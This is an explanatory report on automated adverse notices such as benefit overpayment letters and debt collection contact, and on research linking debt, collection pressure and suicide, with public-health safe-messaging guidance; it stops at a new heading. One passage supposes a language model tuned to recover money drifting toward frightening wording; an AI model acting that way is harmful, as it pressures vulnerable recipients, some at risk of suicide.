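# Automated AI notices and advice that can harm vulnerable people

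## What an adverse notice is and how it can do harm

Organisations have always had to send people bad news: a debt to repay, a benefit that has stopped, a rule they have broken, an application that has failed. Increasingly, software picks who gets such a message, generates the words and deals with the reply. Some of the people who get one are already in serious distress, and some are thinking about suicide. The practical questions are which features of these messages do harm, how anyone would know, and what an automated system should never send at all. (Samaritans answer calls in the UK and Ireland, free and at any hour, on 116 123. In the US, people can call or text 988.)

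### One letter, from match to collector

In this hypothetical example, a carer in England looks after her father, works part-time in a shop and receives carer's allowance, a weekly benefit for people who care for someone at least 35 hours a week. The first steps of the example follow how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the benefit.

A carer may earn only up to a limit, which the government raised to £196 a week after deductions in April 2025. The tax authority, HMRC, passes earnings data to the DWP, which uses them to contact people who appear to have exceeded the limit, according to a government statement in the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025). The match compares earnings with the limit, but our carer's hours vary, and someone has to decide how to treat a busy fortnight before Christmas. Liz Sayce, who reviewed these overpayments for the government,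 said in *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance* that it "simply wasn't clear" which fluctuations carers should report. An officer reading the file might or might not have noticed this difficulty, but a matching rule applies whatever answer its designers chose.

Alerts used to wait for staff to work through them, and some carers ended up with debts going back years. The DWP now plans to act on every alert, and much faster, according to *Government to reassess Carer's Allowance overpayments*, a summary by Contact, a charity for families with disabled children. This would be mostly good for carers, since a debt caught in the third week is small. But officers would no longer choose which alerts to follow up with a letter.

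The rest of this example describes a system that a sender could build with current tools, not the DWP's own system. A language model (software that generates text from patterns in a large amount of earlier text) uses the amount, the dates and the carer's record to write a letter. A clerk would once have chosen a standard letter, and could have rung her first. A mailing system sends the letter overnight by post, email and text, whereas a clerk who knew that her father had just gone into hospital could have held it for a week. After fourteen days without an answer, a timer triggers a reminder, and nobody asks why she hasn't replied. When she replies that the hours are wrong, a classifier files her message as a dispute or as a refusal to pay. On a set date the system adds a penalty or passes the debt to a collector, a step that used to need a supervisor's signature.

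Clerks were often hurried, harsh or wrong. But a clerk at any of these points could stop the process for a reason nobody had written down in advance.

### Notices and advice

The carer's letter is an *adverse notice*, a message telling a person of a loss, demand, accusation or refusal that affects them. The *sender* is the organisation that decides how to use the system and on whose behalf the message goes out. The *recipient* is the person the message reaches. She did not ask for it, and she is not the software developer's customer, so she cannot switch to another product when the software works badly.

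Asking a chatbot what to do about the letter is different from receiving it, because she picks the moment, can rephrase the question or close the window, and usually owes no money to the company behind the chatbot. She can still be harmed by relying on its answers or by what she confides. The distinction between advice and notice is less clear if she types her question into the sender's own chat window. She started that exchange, but only because of the notice, and the sender still wants to be paid, so it makes sense to treat the replies as part of the notice.

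### Five sources of harm

A notice can hurt its recipient in at least five ways, and repairing one of them leaves the others in place.

The claim in a notice may be false. According to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026), the department rescinded almost 200 non-criminal fines issued between 2023 and 2025. It blamed procedural errors and "insufficient evidence", not software. Automation matters here mainly because one bad rule produces the same false claim for everyone it matches, as happened under Australia's Robodebt scheme.

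A notice can also do harm when its claim is right but its wording frightens or confuses. *A silent killer* (Bond and Holkar, 2018), a report for the British charity the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, examines how creditors lay out arrears letters. Most letters include details of where to find help, but often only after a stark warning about what happens to people who do not pay. Readers in difficulty see the warning and stop reading, so they can miss the details of where to find help.

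The number and timing of messages can also do harm. *Collection contact* means the letters, calls, texts, emails and visits meant to get a person to pay an overdue debt. Each creditor sets its own limit on this contact, and each limit looks reasonable to the creditor that set it. Bond (2026), in *Banks' role in suicide prevention*, gives the example of a limit of five outbound calls a day on a single product. Someone behind on three such products could receive fifteen calls in a day even if every limit were respected, and one person with experience of debt reported that number to the charity.

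A fourth kind of harm occurs when people who receive a notice cannot reach a person to discuss it. They can be left with a debt because of an error that a short conversation would clear up. Bond quotes a debtor whose creditor kept ringing, but who got the creditor's payment line on picking up. Deadlines make this worse. CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000* reports that the US Social Security Administration gave her 30 days to repay the $35,000, or it would halve her benefits while it collected the money.

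Finally, even if the claim is correct, the letter is clear and kind, it arrives only once, and a helpful person answers the phone, the carer still owes money that she does not have. Only a decision about the debt itself can change that, such as taking smaller deductions, allowing more time, or writing some of it off. This last source of harm also complicates the evidence on the other four. Recipients get the bad news and the message together, so when one comes to harm, it is hard to say how much the message contributed.

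### Suicidality, and what counts as a cause

*Suicidality* is the range from suicidal thoughts through plans and attempts to death by suicide. Bond and Holkar present it as a continuum along which people move in both directions, often repeatedly. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it. Those who do usually make an attempt within a year of the thoughts beginning. Measuring a notice's effects only by deaths would miss nearly all of the distress along this continuum.

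A suicide rarely has one cause. Social problems, life events, ways of thinking and personality combine differently in each person. This section distinguishes three words that people often use loosely.

A *risk factor* is something associated with higher rates of suicidality in a group. One example is *problem debt*, which means having been seriously behind on bills or credit payments, or disconnected by a utility, in the past year. In English survey data, people in problem debt are about three times as likely as others to have had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The association alone doesn't show why. Debt may drive people to despair, an illness may bring on both the debt and the despair, or both explanations may be true. A *trigger* is an event that sets off a crisis soon afterward in someone already vulnerable. A *cause* is something without which the outcome would not have happened,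 or would have been less likely, and an outcome can have many causes.

One contributor to Bond and Holkar's research described a hospital admission after a suicide attempt, a few hours after learning that a benefit had stopped with no explanation. The timing makes the stopped benefit a plausible trigger, but it doesn't show what else that person was living with or whether an explanation would have prevented the attempt.

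Senders cannot reliably avoid the problem by working out who is in danger. An *at-risk person* is someone whose circumstances or health make serious distress, self-harm or suicide more likely than usual. A bank or benefits office can often recognise the circumstances, but predicting what an individual will do is much harder. O'Connor and Kirtley (2018), in *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*, judged that prediction was no better than fifty years earlier, and *Testing the Integrated Motivational-Volitional Model of suicidal behavior*, a study of young people in Denmark, reports that the known risk factors predict deaths only slightly better than chance. Bond and Holkar sensibly conclude that, since many at-risk people will neither speak up nor fit a profile, firms should change the most stressful parts of the process for everybody.

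### Defeat, entrapment, shame and the unopened letter

O'Connor and Kirtley's model is one of the leading psychological accounts of how suicidal thoughts begin. In the model, background conditions such as poverty or early adversity combine with stressful events and can leave a person feeling *defeated*, meaning brought down or humiliated. If the person also sees no escape, defeat turns into *entrapment*, which in the model leads most directly to suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is more likely to lead to these thoughts if the person feels like a burden to others or has little support, and less likely if they have reasons for living and a sense of connection. Separate factors govern whether a person acts on the thoughts.

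*Trapped in my inner prison* lists money problems among the outside circumstances that make people feel trapped, and a client interviewed for *Understanding financial hardship and financial recovery among clients in supported accommodation services* called falling into debt "a kind of defeat". Someone who receives a notice demanding a large sum on a short deadline, with no one to ring, is in a situation close to entrapment.

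Xiao, Wetherall and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Temporal Mediation Within the Motivational Phase*, surveyed 2,518 UK adults three times in the spring of 2020. Defeat in the first survey predicted entrapment in the second, and entrapment predicted suicidal thoughts in the third, after the researchers adjusted for entrapment and suicidal thoughts at the start. Defeat had no detectable direct effect on suicidal thoughts once entrapment was included in the analysis. This is decent support for the order of events, but the study was observational, the surveys all fell within six weeks of the first Covid lockdown, and people with suicidal thoughts were more likely to drop out. Results elsewhere are mixed. O'Connor and Kirtley cite a year-long study in which defeat predicted later suicidal thoughts and entrapment did not. Applying the model to letters is only an inference from this work,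 though a reasonable one.

Shame helps to explain why people stop opening the post. *Financial shame spirals* (Gladstone, Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes shame from guilt. Guilt is about a bad act and pushes people to repair it, while shame is about the whole self and pushes them to hide. In one experiment, 301 adults imagined being a man in a video who talked about either his shame over his debts or an ordinary day, and then sorted a pretend inbox. Of those who watched the ordinary-day video, 78.4% chose to read a message about an overdue payment at once, compared with 57.5% of those who watched the debt video. Choices about the other emails did not differ between the groups. However, the ordinary-day video never mentioned money trouble, so some of the gap may come from thinking about debt rather than from shame. Bank records from the same research give a little support for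 the role of shame. Customers who said they felt ashamed of financial difficulties were more likely to have incurred late fees or taken payday loans, and guilt showed no such link once the analysis took shame into account.

Hilbert, Noordewier and colleagues (2024), in *Financial scarcity and financial avoidance*, had 62 students run a simulated household, half of them on too little income, and tracked their eyes as bills appeared on the screen. The students who were short of money put off paying more often, but they did not look away from the bills. The late payments are weaker evidence of avoidance than they seem, because a person short of cash has good reason to postpone a bill when delay costs nothing. The eye tracking does not tell us much about whether people avoid opening their mail, because each letter was already open on the screen for fifteen seconds.

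The effect of avoidance on a collection process is clearer. Bond and Holkar describe the same process from the creditor's side and the customer's. The creditor sees a customer who is "not engaging", so the calls and letters continue and the case escalates. The customer gets several calls a day from unknown numbers and is too afraid to answer because she has nothing to pay with. She throws letters away before she gets to the part about help. Staff read her silence as refusal. A system that escalates when customers don't respond will put heavy pressure on some of the people least able to do so.

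### What language models add to templates

A template is a fixed text with blanks for a name, an amount and a date. A lawyer or a debt charity can read it once and know what every recipient will see. A sender using a language model can fit the wording to each person, write in that person's own language and put the offer of help at the top. But the model can also produce a sentence that no one at the organisation has read. If the sender tunes the system to bring in money, the wording may shift towards whatever gets people to pay fastest, which could well be frightening them. Whether recipients fare better or worse with generated notices than with templates is an open question.

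The larger change is that a model, unlike a template, can hold a conversation, so it can explain a calculation at midnight and arrange a payment plan. The recipient may also make a *disclosure*, saying openly or indirectly that she is thinking of suicide. Bond notes that veiled remarks, such as that things are "just too hard", can be harder to interpret than explicit ones, particularly for staff with little training or experience. Responding well matters as much as noticing the disclosure. Many firms rely on *signposting*, which means giving the person a helpline's details and leaving her to make contact. She may not be able to start again with another stranger after the effort of telling the first, so Bond recommends a *warm referral*, where someone connects her to the service directly.

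Human collectors tire, go home and must be paid for every hour on the phone, which gave recipients some protection even where no rule did. An automated call or message costs so little that a sender saves almost nothing by stopping after the second reminder. People in the UK now also use AI to write complaints, and TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that public bodies are struggling with the volume. If senders and recipients both generate more messages and the number of staff stays the same, a carer whose letter contains a real error may wait longer for a person who can correct it.

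## Studies of debt, debt collection and suicide

People in debt are more likely than others to think about suicide, to attempt it and to die by it. Researchers know much less about whether letters and calls from collectors add to the risk, because the people who receive them are nearly always in debt as well. Even a strong statistical link doesn't show what would happen if a creditor wrote off a debt or stopped calling. When a charity in the United States cancelled the medical debts of randomly chosen people, those people were no less depressed afterwards.

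### Deaths among registered debtors in Sweden

In Sweden, a creditor with a court order or similar ruling can ask a government agency, the Swedish Enforcement Authority, to collect a debt. If that fails, the agency enters the debt in a register. *Financial indebtedness and suicide* (Rojas, 2021) followed 180,842 people aged 18 to 64 whose debts were registered between 2015 and 2017, and counted suicides in the year after registration. The comparison group was 928,265 people from the general population with a similar mix of ages, genders and regions.

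There were 112 suicides among the debtors, about 62 per 100,000 people, and 146 in the comparison group, about 16 per 100,000. The difference is large, but more than 99.9% of the debtors did not die by suicide that year, so being on the register is a poor predictor of any one person's suicide.

Debtors differ from other people in many ways besides debt, and Rojas adjusted for some of them in stages. The results are given as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. For an outcome this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates. The odds ratio was 3.94 before any adjustment. Adjusting for age, gender, birthplace, region and being single lowered it only slightly, to 3.84. It fell to 2.77 when Rojas added signs of earlier mental illness, namely antidepressant prescriptions and hospital stays for substance use or schizophrenia.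 Adding unemployment, social assistance, education and criminal convictions lowered it to 2.50, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.92 to 3.27. The adjustments together removed about half of the excess risk.

Better records might have explained more of the link between debt and suicide. Prescriptions identify only people who sought treatment, and hospital stays identify only the most severely ill. The records did not cover gambling, divorce or chronic pain. The adjustments also used information from the calendar year before registration, so they missed anyone who fell ill in the spring and had a debt registered that autumn.

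Epidemiologists have a formula for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to fully explain an odds ratio R. The factor would have to be about R + √(R × (R − 1)) times as common among debtors as among other people, and would also have to multiply the risk of suicide by that amount. For an odds ratio of 2.50, that is 4.4. This is a high threshold for one factor, but some factors meet it. In Rojas's data, hospital treatment for substance use was about eight times as common among debtors, and its odds ratio for suicide was 5.69. Rojas had already adjusted for that treatment, but several weaker factors could together have the same effect. Hidden differences probably account for some of the remaining association, but are unlikely to account for all of it. Rojas's conclusion that debt has a "detrimental impact" on suicide risk is worded more firmly than an observational study can justify.

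Rojas also looked at whether the agency's harsher measures explained the deaths. In 23,965 cases it had taken money from the debtor's earnings, sold property or carried out an eviction, and 24 of these people died by suicide. Their adjusted odds ratio was 2.89 (confidence interval 1.84 to 4.53), compared with 2.43 for debtors who had faced none of these measures. Rojas infers that being unable to repay is dangerous enough without them. This seems too strong, given the wide confidence interval and the small number of deaths in the enforcement group. The comparison also makes that group look safer than it was, because debtors entered it only if they lived long enough for enforcement to happen.

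The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effects of letters and calls, because everyone on the register had already been through a failed attempt at collection, and Rojas had no record of how often anyone had written to them or phoned them.

### Debtors who cleared their debts

If owing money keeps suicide risk high, people who get out of debt should have a lower risk than people who don't. In *Status of Debtor Registration at an Enforcement Authority and Risk of Nonfatal Suicide Attempt*, Rojas (2022) checked whether people whose debts went onto the register in 2016 still had an active debt in January 2018, then counted their hospital admissions for suicide attempts over the next two years.

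Of the 16,920 people who still had an active debt, 161 (0.95%) were hospitalized after a suicide attempt, as were 96 (0.24%) of the 40,119 whose debts were no longer active and 300 (0.10%) of the 301,714 who had never been on the register. The odds were 4.00 times as high for people with active debts as for people with cleared debts, and 2.21 times as high after adjustment (confidence interval 1.70 to 2.87). People with cleared debts had higher odds than people who had never been registered, but this difference was clear only among those with no earlier psychiatric hospital stay.

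Rojas had predicted this pattern, reasoning that repaying a debt restores a sense of control and self-esteem. But the people who cleared their debts had better prospects from the start. About a third of them had studied beyond upper secondary school, compared with 16% of those still in debt, and they were less than half as likely to have had a psychiatric hospital stay. Rojas adjusted for both, using records from 2014 and 2015, but the analysis doesn't cover what happened to people between the registration of the debt in 2016 and the check in 2018. Someone who became seriously depressed in those months might well have stopped repaying and later attempted suicide, and would appear in the data as harmed by an active debt.

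The study also misses many suicide attempts, because only about half of those in Sweden lead to hospital care, and Rojas left out everyone who died during the study period. The "active" group includes people who already had some relief because they had obtained a formal decision to restructure their debts.

These results are a good reason to offer debt advice to people on the register, who are clearly a high-risk group. We can't tell from the results whether paying off someone's debt for them would lower their risk to that of people who paid off their own.

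### English surveys, and people with several debts

Hospital and death records miss most people who are suicidal. Interviewers for England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey ask a representative sample of adults about suicide directly. Bond and Holkar used the 2014 survey of just over 7,500 people. Among the 7% in problem debt, 13% had thought about suicide in the past year, compared with 4% of everyone else.

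Those percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 3.6, which fell to 1.8 after adjustment for age, gender, employment and traumatic events. The adjustment did not include mental illness, although adjusting for it made the biggest difference in the Swedish study of deaths.

In the past year, 3% of people in problem debt had attempted suicide, compared with 0.8% of others. Bond and Holkar also found that 5% of people with two or more problem debts had attempted suicide, compared with 1% of people with one or none. They suggest that the combined contact from separate creditors may explain this difference. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and people with several debts probably also owe more and have been in trouble for longer. The numbers are also small. If 7% of the sample was in problem debt and 3% of those people had attempted suicide, that is about sixteen people, and the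 figure for several debts is based on some of those sixteen.

In *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, Butt, Randall and colleagues report lifetime figures from the next survey, in 2023/4. Among adults with problem debt, 39.4% had experienced suicidal thoughts and 21.2% had attempted suicide, compared with 23.8% and 6.6% of other adults. Bond and Holkar's figure of 13% covers a single year, so the difference between it and 39.4% is not evidence of a rise. The official trend, which uses the same question each time, shows that suicidal thoughts in the past year rose from 3.8% of all 16 to 74 year olds in 2000 to 6.7% in 2023/4.

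Lifetime figures are also less useful for working out cause and effect. A man of 45 who is behind on his credit card now and attempted suicide at 19 counts towards the 21.2%, although his credit card debt played no part in the attempt. If the illness behind the attempt later made him lose jobs, it may help to explain the debt.

### What collection contact adds

None of this research measured contact. *Debt Collection Pressure and Mental Health* (Rhodes, Dwyer and Houle, 2024) came closer, using an American survey that follows the same people over many years. Among 7,236 members of the survey's 1997 cohort, more than one in three had faced pressure from debt collectors by around the age of 40. Rhodes gave the figure as one in four in a summary written before publication. The pressure was more common among people on low incomes and among Black respondents. It was associated with greater psychological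 distress, especially among people on low incomes.

Rhodes and colleagues reached this result partly with a method called *fixed effects*, which compares each person with herself at other times. The model for a woman's distress in a given year is D = bC + a + e, where C records whether collectors were pressing her that year, b is the distress that goes with the pressure, a covers everything about her that never changes, and e covers everything else. Subtracting her own average across all the years from each side removes a, because a is the same every year. So a hard childhood, an anxious temperament or a lifelong habit of overspending cannot produce a false link between collection and distress, even if nobody measured it.

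The method cannot rule out the effects of other things that changed at about the same time as the pressure. Suppose a woman loses her job in March, misses payments from June and first hears from a collector in September. Her distress that year will be above her own average, but the method cannot separate the effects of the job loss, the debt and the collector. It also cannot establish whether the distress or the collector came first, since a woman who is already becoming depressed may stop opening bills and attract a collector for that reason.

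Rhodes and colleagues therefore also ran models that adjust for earlier distress. Comparing people who started out equally distressed helps to work out what came first, but unlike the earlier models, these don't control for unmeasured lasting differences between people. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that their results agree in direction.

*Household indebtedness and well-being*, an Australian study, illustrates how much fixed effects can reduce the estimated link between debt and health. In a comparison between people, a given rise in credit card debt relative to income was associated with a mental health score 0.065 standard deviations lower. With fixed effects, the difference shrank to 0.023 and was only marginally significant. For satisfaction with health, it shrank from 0.100 to 0.030. Some of this shrinkage may be artificial, because errors in people's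 answers matter more when the analysis uses only changes over time. Even so, a simple comparison of debtors with non-debtors probably overstates the effect of debt by a good deal.

The American cohort is the best evidence here that collection pressure in particular is bad for people, but it concerns distress, not suicidal thoughts or attempts.

### How often creditors write and ring

Frequency is the easiest feature of contact for a sender to change. For *Debts and despair*, Murray and Bond (2023) commissioned an online poll of 2,069 UK adults in October 2023. About 270 of them had recently fallen behind on credit cards, loans or similar products. These people heard from their creditors seven times a month on average. Half heard from them five times or fewer, and about a quarter heard from them sixteen times or more. The frequency of contact made 49% feel harassed, 43% found the tone threatening,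 and only 27% called recent contact helpful.

Murray and Bond argue that there is a "tipping point". Among people who received four or fewer letters or emails a month, 47% felt harassed, compared with 86% of those who received five or more (85% in the report's summary). Similarly, 57% of people who got four or fewer phone calls reported a bad effect on their mental health, against 91% of those who got more.

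The gap is probably too wide to be chance, but comparing two groups cannot show a tipping point. If the sense of harassment rose steadily with every extra letter, splitting people at three, five or eight letters would produce the same kind of gap. The samples are also small. Murray and Bond (2023) report in *Appendix B*, their note on methods, that 175 respondents had received more than one letter or email in the past month and 133 more than one call or text. A firm that set its limit at four letters a month on this evidence would be treating an arbitrary cut-off as a safety threshold.

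People who get more letters also differ from people who get fewer. They are likely to be further behind and to owe more creditors, and 83% of those in arrears were behind on more than one product. Some will have received more calls because they were too anxious to answer the earlier ones. These differences could explain a link between heavy contact and bad feelings even if the last few letters made no difference. Still, people's reports that the frequency of contact made them feel harassed are useful in themselves, and a creditor can act on them without having an explanation for suicide.

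In the poll, half of the people behind on consumer credit reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 13% of those who were up to date. But the question was whether they had experienced such thoughts "as a result of the rise in the cost of living" since February 2022, so it covered rent, food and heating as well as debt, and did not mention creditors. Respondents also had to judge the cause themselves.

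The poll's estimate of suicidality looks high. Seventy-three respondents (3.5%) reported a suicide attempt over about twenty months. In the official survey, 1% of adults reported an attempt in the past year, which would be under 2% over twenty months. Part of the difference may be because people disclose more on a screen than to an interviewer.

Murray and Bond also surveyed 264 people from the charity's panel, whose members have experience of mental health problems. One respondent had told creditors in writing that severe anxiety made the telephone extremely difficult, but several of the creditors kept ringing every two or three days. Another described answering the same questions for everyone who called. These accounts can't show how common such experiences are, but they show how contact hurts people. In both cases the creditors already had the information they needed, but their systems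 didn't use it.

Bond later wrote that threatening contact from several creditors can sometimes trigger suicidality. People's own accounts support this and should be taken seriously, but no study described here has measured how often it happens. Bond also cites a 2017 survey in which one in three frontline collections staff had spoken in the past year to a customer who said they might take their own life. Collectors clearly reach many people in crisis, but they would do so even if their calls were harmless, because debt and crisis often occur together.

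### Cancelling medical debts at random

RIP Medical Debt, an American charity now called Undue Medical Debt, buys unpaid medical bills cheaply and cancels them. For *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief*, Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues (2024) worked with the charity to cancel $169 million of debt for 83,401 people between 2018 and 2020. They assigned the relief at random, so the people who got it and those who didn't should have been alike beforehand in health, income and everything else, which statistical adjustment alone can't guarantee.

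In one of the two experiments, the charity bought debts that had been with collectors for years, and the researchers tracked the results only in credit records. The other used hospital bills a little over a year old, the age at which the hospital would normally have sold them to a debt collector. The charity cancelled an average of $1,321 each for 14,377 people and sent them two letters to tell them. The collector bought the debts of the other 61,496 people and pursued them as usual, giving each account to a new firm roughly every four months to write and phone.

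The researchers then invited 14,922 people from the hospital experiment, all of whom had owed at least $500, to take part in a survey about their health and finances, and 2,888 did. The main measure was the share of people with at least moderate depression on a standard eight-question test. This was 45% in the group that got no relief and 3.2 percentage points higher among people whose debts the charity had cancelled (p = 0.097). If relief had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten. The confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.6 points to a worsening of about 7 points. Anxiety, stress and general health showed no clear change either.

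This result surprised people who knew the field. Before releasing any results, the researchers described the experiment to 45 academics, charity staff and others, including the size of the debts and the low price the charity had paid. Their median prediction was a 7-point fall in depression. In national survey data, people with medical debt are almost twice as likely to be depressed as people without it, and the experts may have attributed too much of that difference to the debt. Medical debt begins with an illness and a shortage of money, and both can cause depression even when no one is trying to collect the debt.

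### The people who got a phone call

In part of the hospital experiment, the charity also phoned some people to make sure they knew about the relief. The call list was again chosen at random and included 4,232 of 8,160 people. Callers spoke to 17% of them and left voicemails for another 41%. Nearly everyone who answered reacted positively or neutrally, and only 19% said they had received the charity's first letter.

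In the April 2024 version of the paper, Kluender and colleagues reported that depression rose among people on the call list (p = 0.029) and did not rise significantly among people who got only letters. Comparing the two groups directly gave weak evidence that the calls did harm (p = 0.093). A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not mean that the groups differ. More than four in ten people on the call list got neither a conversation nor a voicemail, so any harm from the calls would have had to fall on the rest.

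In the April version, debt relief was associated with a 12.4-point rise in depression among the quarter of people with the most medical debt (p = 0.002). Kluender and colleagues had planned to look at this group before they saw the data, which makes the finding harder to dismiss, but they had not expected this result and could not investigate the reason for it. They suggested that help too small to solve people's problems might have reminded them how bad things were, or that unrequested charity might have felt shaming.

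The April version mentioned "detrimental effects for some groups" in its abstract and a "perverse worsening of mental health" in its introduction. In the November version, Kluender and colleagues left the harm to subgroups out of both the abstract and the introduction. They gave more space to credit reports, where relief raised credit scores by a modest 3.4 points if the debt would otherwise have appeared there, and to the general lesson that correlations between medical debt and ill health had not proved causal for this kind of relief. The average estimate for depression was the same in both versions.

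The later emphasis on the average result is safer because that result comes from the full randomized comparison, while the subgroup results come from smaller parts of a survey that four out of five people did not answer. Still, the April findings are a reason for anyone planning to send unexpected messages about money, even good news, to test how recipients react.

### Old medical debt and active pursuit

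This experiment does not rule out harm from debt collection. The charity paid 5.5 cents for each dollar of hospital debt, which suggests that collectors expected to recover little. It also cancelled only one creditor's claim, so a person with rent arrears and credit card debt still owed those, and her other creditors could keep phoning. People who got relief became slightly less likely to pay their other medical bills. The share with another unpaid bill sent to collectors rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a different collector may have pursued some of them instead.

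Relief also came late, after the hospital had been seeking payment for about a year. If the first frightening months cause most of the harm, cancelling the debt afterwards would not undo it. The illness that led to the bill may have persisted too. Many people may not even have known that their debt was gone, since few of those reached by phone remembered the letter.

Medical debt may also carry less shame. Kluender and colleagues cite a national survey in which 60% of Americans blamed companies and institutions for medical debt, while fewer than 40% did so for credit card, car, student or mortgage debt. If shame is part of why people hide from creditors, medical debt may be easier to live with than credit card debt. Other kinds of help have worked better. Kluender and colleagues cite studies in which bankruptcy and student loan forgiveness improved people's finances, and an Oregon experiment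 in which public health insurance reduced depression by about 9 points.

These differences are real, but it is easy to give them too much weight. The experts knew how old and cheap these debts were, and most still expected relief to help. They might well also overestimate the benefits of fewer letters or gentler wording.

The eight-question depression test also omits the nine-question version's question about suicidal thoughts, and the experiment was too small to detect a change in deaths. It did not test the effect of changing the contact while leaving the debt unchanged. A sender would find that test the most useful and is in a good position to run it.

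### What each kind of study supports

There is stronger evidence that debt causes harm than that contact from creditors does, and the evidence for a causal effect is stronger for distress than for suicide. A creditor that cuts its calls from fifteen a day to one can reasonably expect fewer people to feel harassed, but the evidence does not establish that the change would save lives.

| Kind of study | What it supports | Strength |
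|---|---|---|
| Swedish records of deaths | Registered debtors die by suicide more often than similar people | Strong for the link, moderate for debt as one cause among several |
| Swedish records of cleared and active debts | People who remain in debt have more hospital-treated attempts than people who get out | Strong for the link, weak for the benefit of clearing a debt |
| English population surveys | Suicidal thoughts and attempts are more common among people in problem debt | Strong for the link, weak for the extra risk from several debts |
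| American cohort followed over time | People are more distressed when collectors are pressing them | Moderate for distress, no evidence on suicidality |
| UK poll on creditor contact | Many people in arrears feel harassed, especially those who hear from creditors most | Good for how people feel, weak for any safe number of contacts |
| Random cancellation of medical debt | Cancelling hospital debt about a year old does not noticeably reduce depression | Strong for that kind of debt, weak for active pursuit by several creditors |

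## Public-health guidance on suicide, and letters that offer support

Little research on debt examines how a letter's wording affects someone who is thinking about suicide, but two other fields deal directly with words and suicide. Researchers have studied what happens after news stories about suicide, and public-health bodies have turned the findings into detailed rules. Hospitals have also tried sending short, kind letters and texts to people who were recently in a suicidal crisis. A sender of adverse notices might want to borrow from both fields, but both apply only in part because such a notice is a private demand.

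### Rules for talking about suicide in public

*Safe messaging* is public-health guidance on communicating about suicide without raising risk. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention produce a version for journalists, *Preventing suicide*, whose fourth edition came out in 2023. Most of its rules are meant to prevent imitation. After news of a suicide, some vulnerable people become more likely to attempt it themselves, especially if they identify with the person who died. Researchers call this the *Werther effect*, after a Goethe novel whose hero's suicide some readers appeared to imitate.

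WHO advises journalists not to describe the method of a suicide or identify the place, because such details can show a vulnerable reader what to do. Photographs are risky because a reader may remember the image later, during a crisis. Quoting from a suicide note can make the death seem romantic and encourage readers to identify with the person who died. WHO also advises editors to keep these stories off the front page, leave the word "suicide" out of headlines and avoid needless repetition, since imitation is more likely after prominent and repeated coverage.

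Under other rules, journalists should not blame a suicide on one thing, such as the end of a relationship, because this is inaccurate and because readers going through the same thing may identify with the person who died. They also should not present suicide as a common response to trouble or a solution to it. WHO prefers "died by suicide" to "committed suicide", which implies a crime and adds to the stigma that keeps people from seeking help.

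Journalists are also advised to include details of where to find help in every story, ideally at the beginning. The list should be short, because a long one can leave readers unsure whom to ring, and journalists should check regularly that the details are correct. WHO encourages stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis, as long as their recovery doesn't look so heroic that it seems out of reach. It also advises journalists to lead with facts instead of debunking myths, because the public tends to remember the myths.

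Unlike a newspaper, a teenager posting about a friend has no editor to enforce such rules. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) revises an Australian guideline for young people who discuss suicide and self-harm on social media. The researchers drew 427 possible rules from 149 journal articles, 52 other documents and six roundtables. Then 29 professionals and 74 young people, most of whom had experience of self-harm or suicide, rated the rules over two rounds.

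The final guideline has 191 items, covering posting and viewing content, livestreams, online communities, bereavement and advice for influencers. Much of this has no equivalent in a newspaper, because a post can draw replies within seconds and its author may be at risk too. For example, the panels rated a proposal that young people should plan what to do if a post upsets them. Agreement among experts and young people is a sensible basis for advice, but it doesn't show that following the advice reduces suicidality. When Robinson and colleagues published the update, a randomised trial of social media content based on the original guideline was still in progress.

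### The evidence behind the rules

After sensational news coverage of a celebrity's suicide, the suicide rate rises by an average of 13% over the next month or two, according to the high-quality studies WHO cites. Deaths by the reported method rise by about 30%. WHO gives no margin of error for these averages and notes that results vary greatly between cases. The increase usually peaks within three days and levels off by about two weeks, though it can last longer. After one American actor's death, there were 1,841 more suicides than expected in about five months, a rise of 10%.

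Researchers can't assign news coverage at random, so nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing suicide rates before and after a story, and other events in the same weeks could have affected the rates. But several findings suggest that the coverage itself matters. In an early American study, suicides rose significantly in 26 of the 33 months with a front-page suicide story. After an Austrian newspaper covered a celebrity's death, suicides rose most in the regions where it had the most readers. The extra deaths are also concentrated in the method the media described, which a recession or a cold winter would not explain. Rates don't dip afterwards, as they would if the stories had only brought forward deaths that were about to happen anyway.

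Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers and concluded that most of the research points to a causal link between media coverage and suicide. Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, also found that most of their 56 articles supported an association, but warned of reporting bias, which can make published findings look more consistent than the full results. The evidence for imitation after sensational coverage of celebrity suicides is strong, but the 13% figure should not be applied to a short report about someone the public has never heard of.

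Guidelines appear to reduce the harm when journalists follow them. After Viennese newspapers toned down their reporting of one type of suicide, those deaths fell by 75%, and the city's overall suicide rate fell by 20%. This evidence comes from one city with no randomised comparison, so other changes may have contributed to these falls, particularly the one in the overall rate.

Stories of recovery may do some good. Researchers call this the *Papageno effect*, after a character in a Mozart opera who is suicidal until others remind him of alternatives. The first study found that suicide rates fell in areas where many people had seen reports about someone coping with a crisis. Eight randomised trials of recovery stories and other educational material followed. According to WHO, the pooled results show that the stories slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable people. Because the trials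 were randomised, they are better evidence of cause and effect than most of the work on harmful coverage, but they don't show whether the stories reduce deaths.

One study of deaths examined the effect of an American hip hop song whose title was the number of the national suicide helpline. Over the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the helpline received over 9,000 more calls (6.9%) and there were 245 fewer suicides (5.5%) than expected. If the extra calls explained the whole fall, they would have prevented one death for about every 37 calls, which seems implausibly high. The song may also have helped people who never called, or part of the fall may have been chance.

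### Which rules suit an adverse notice

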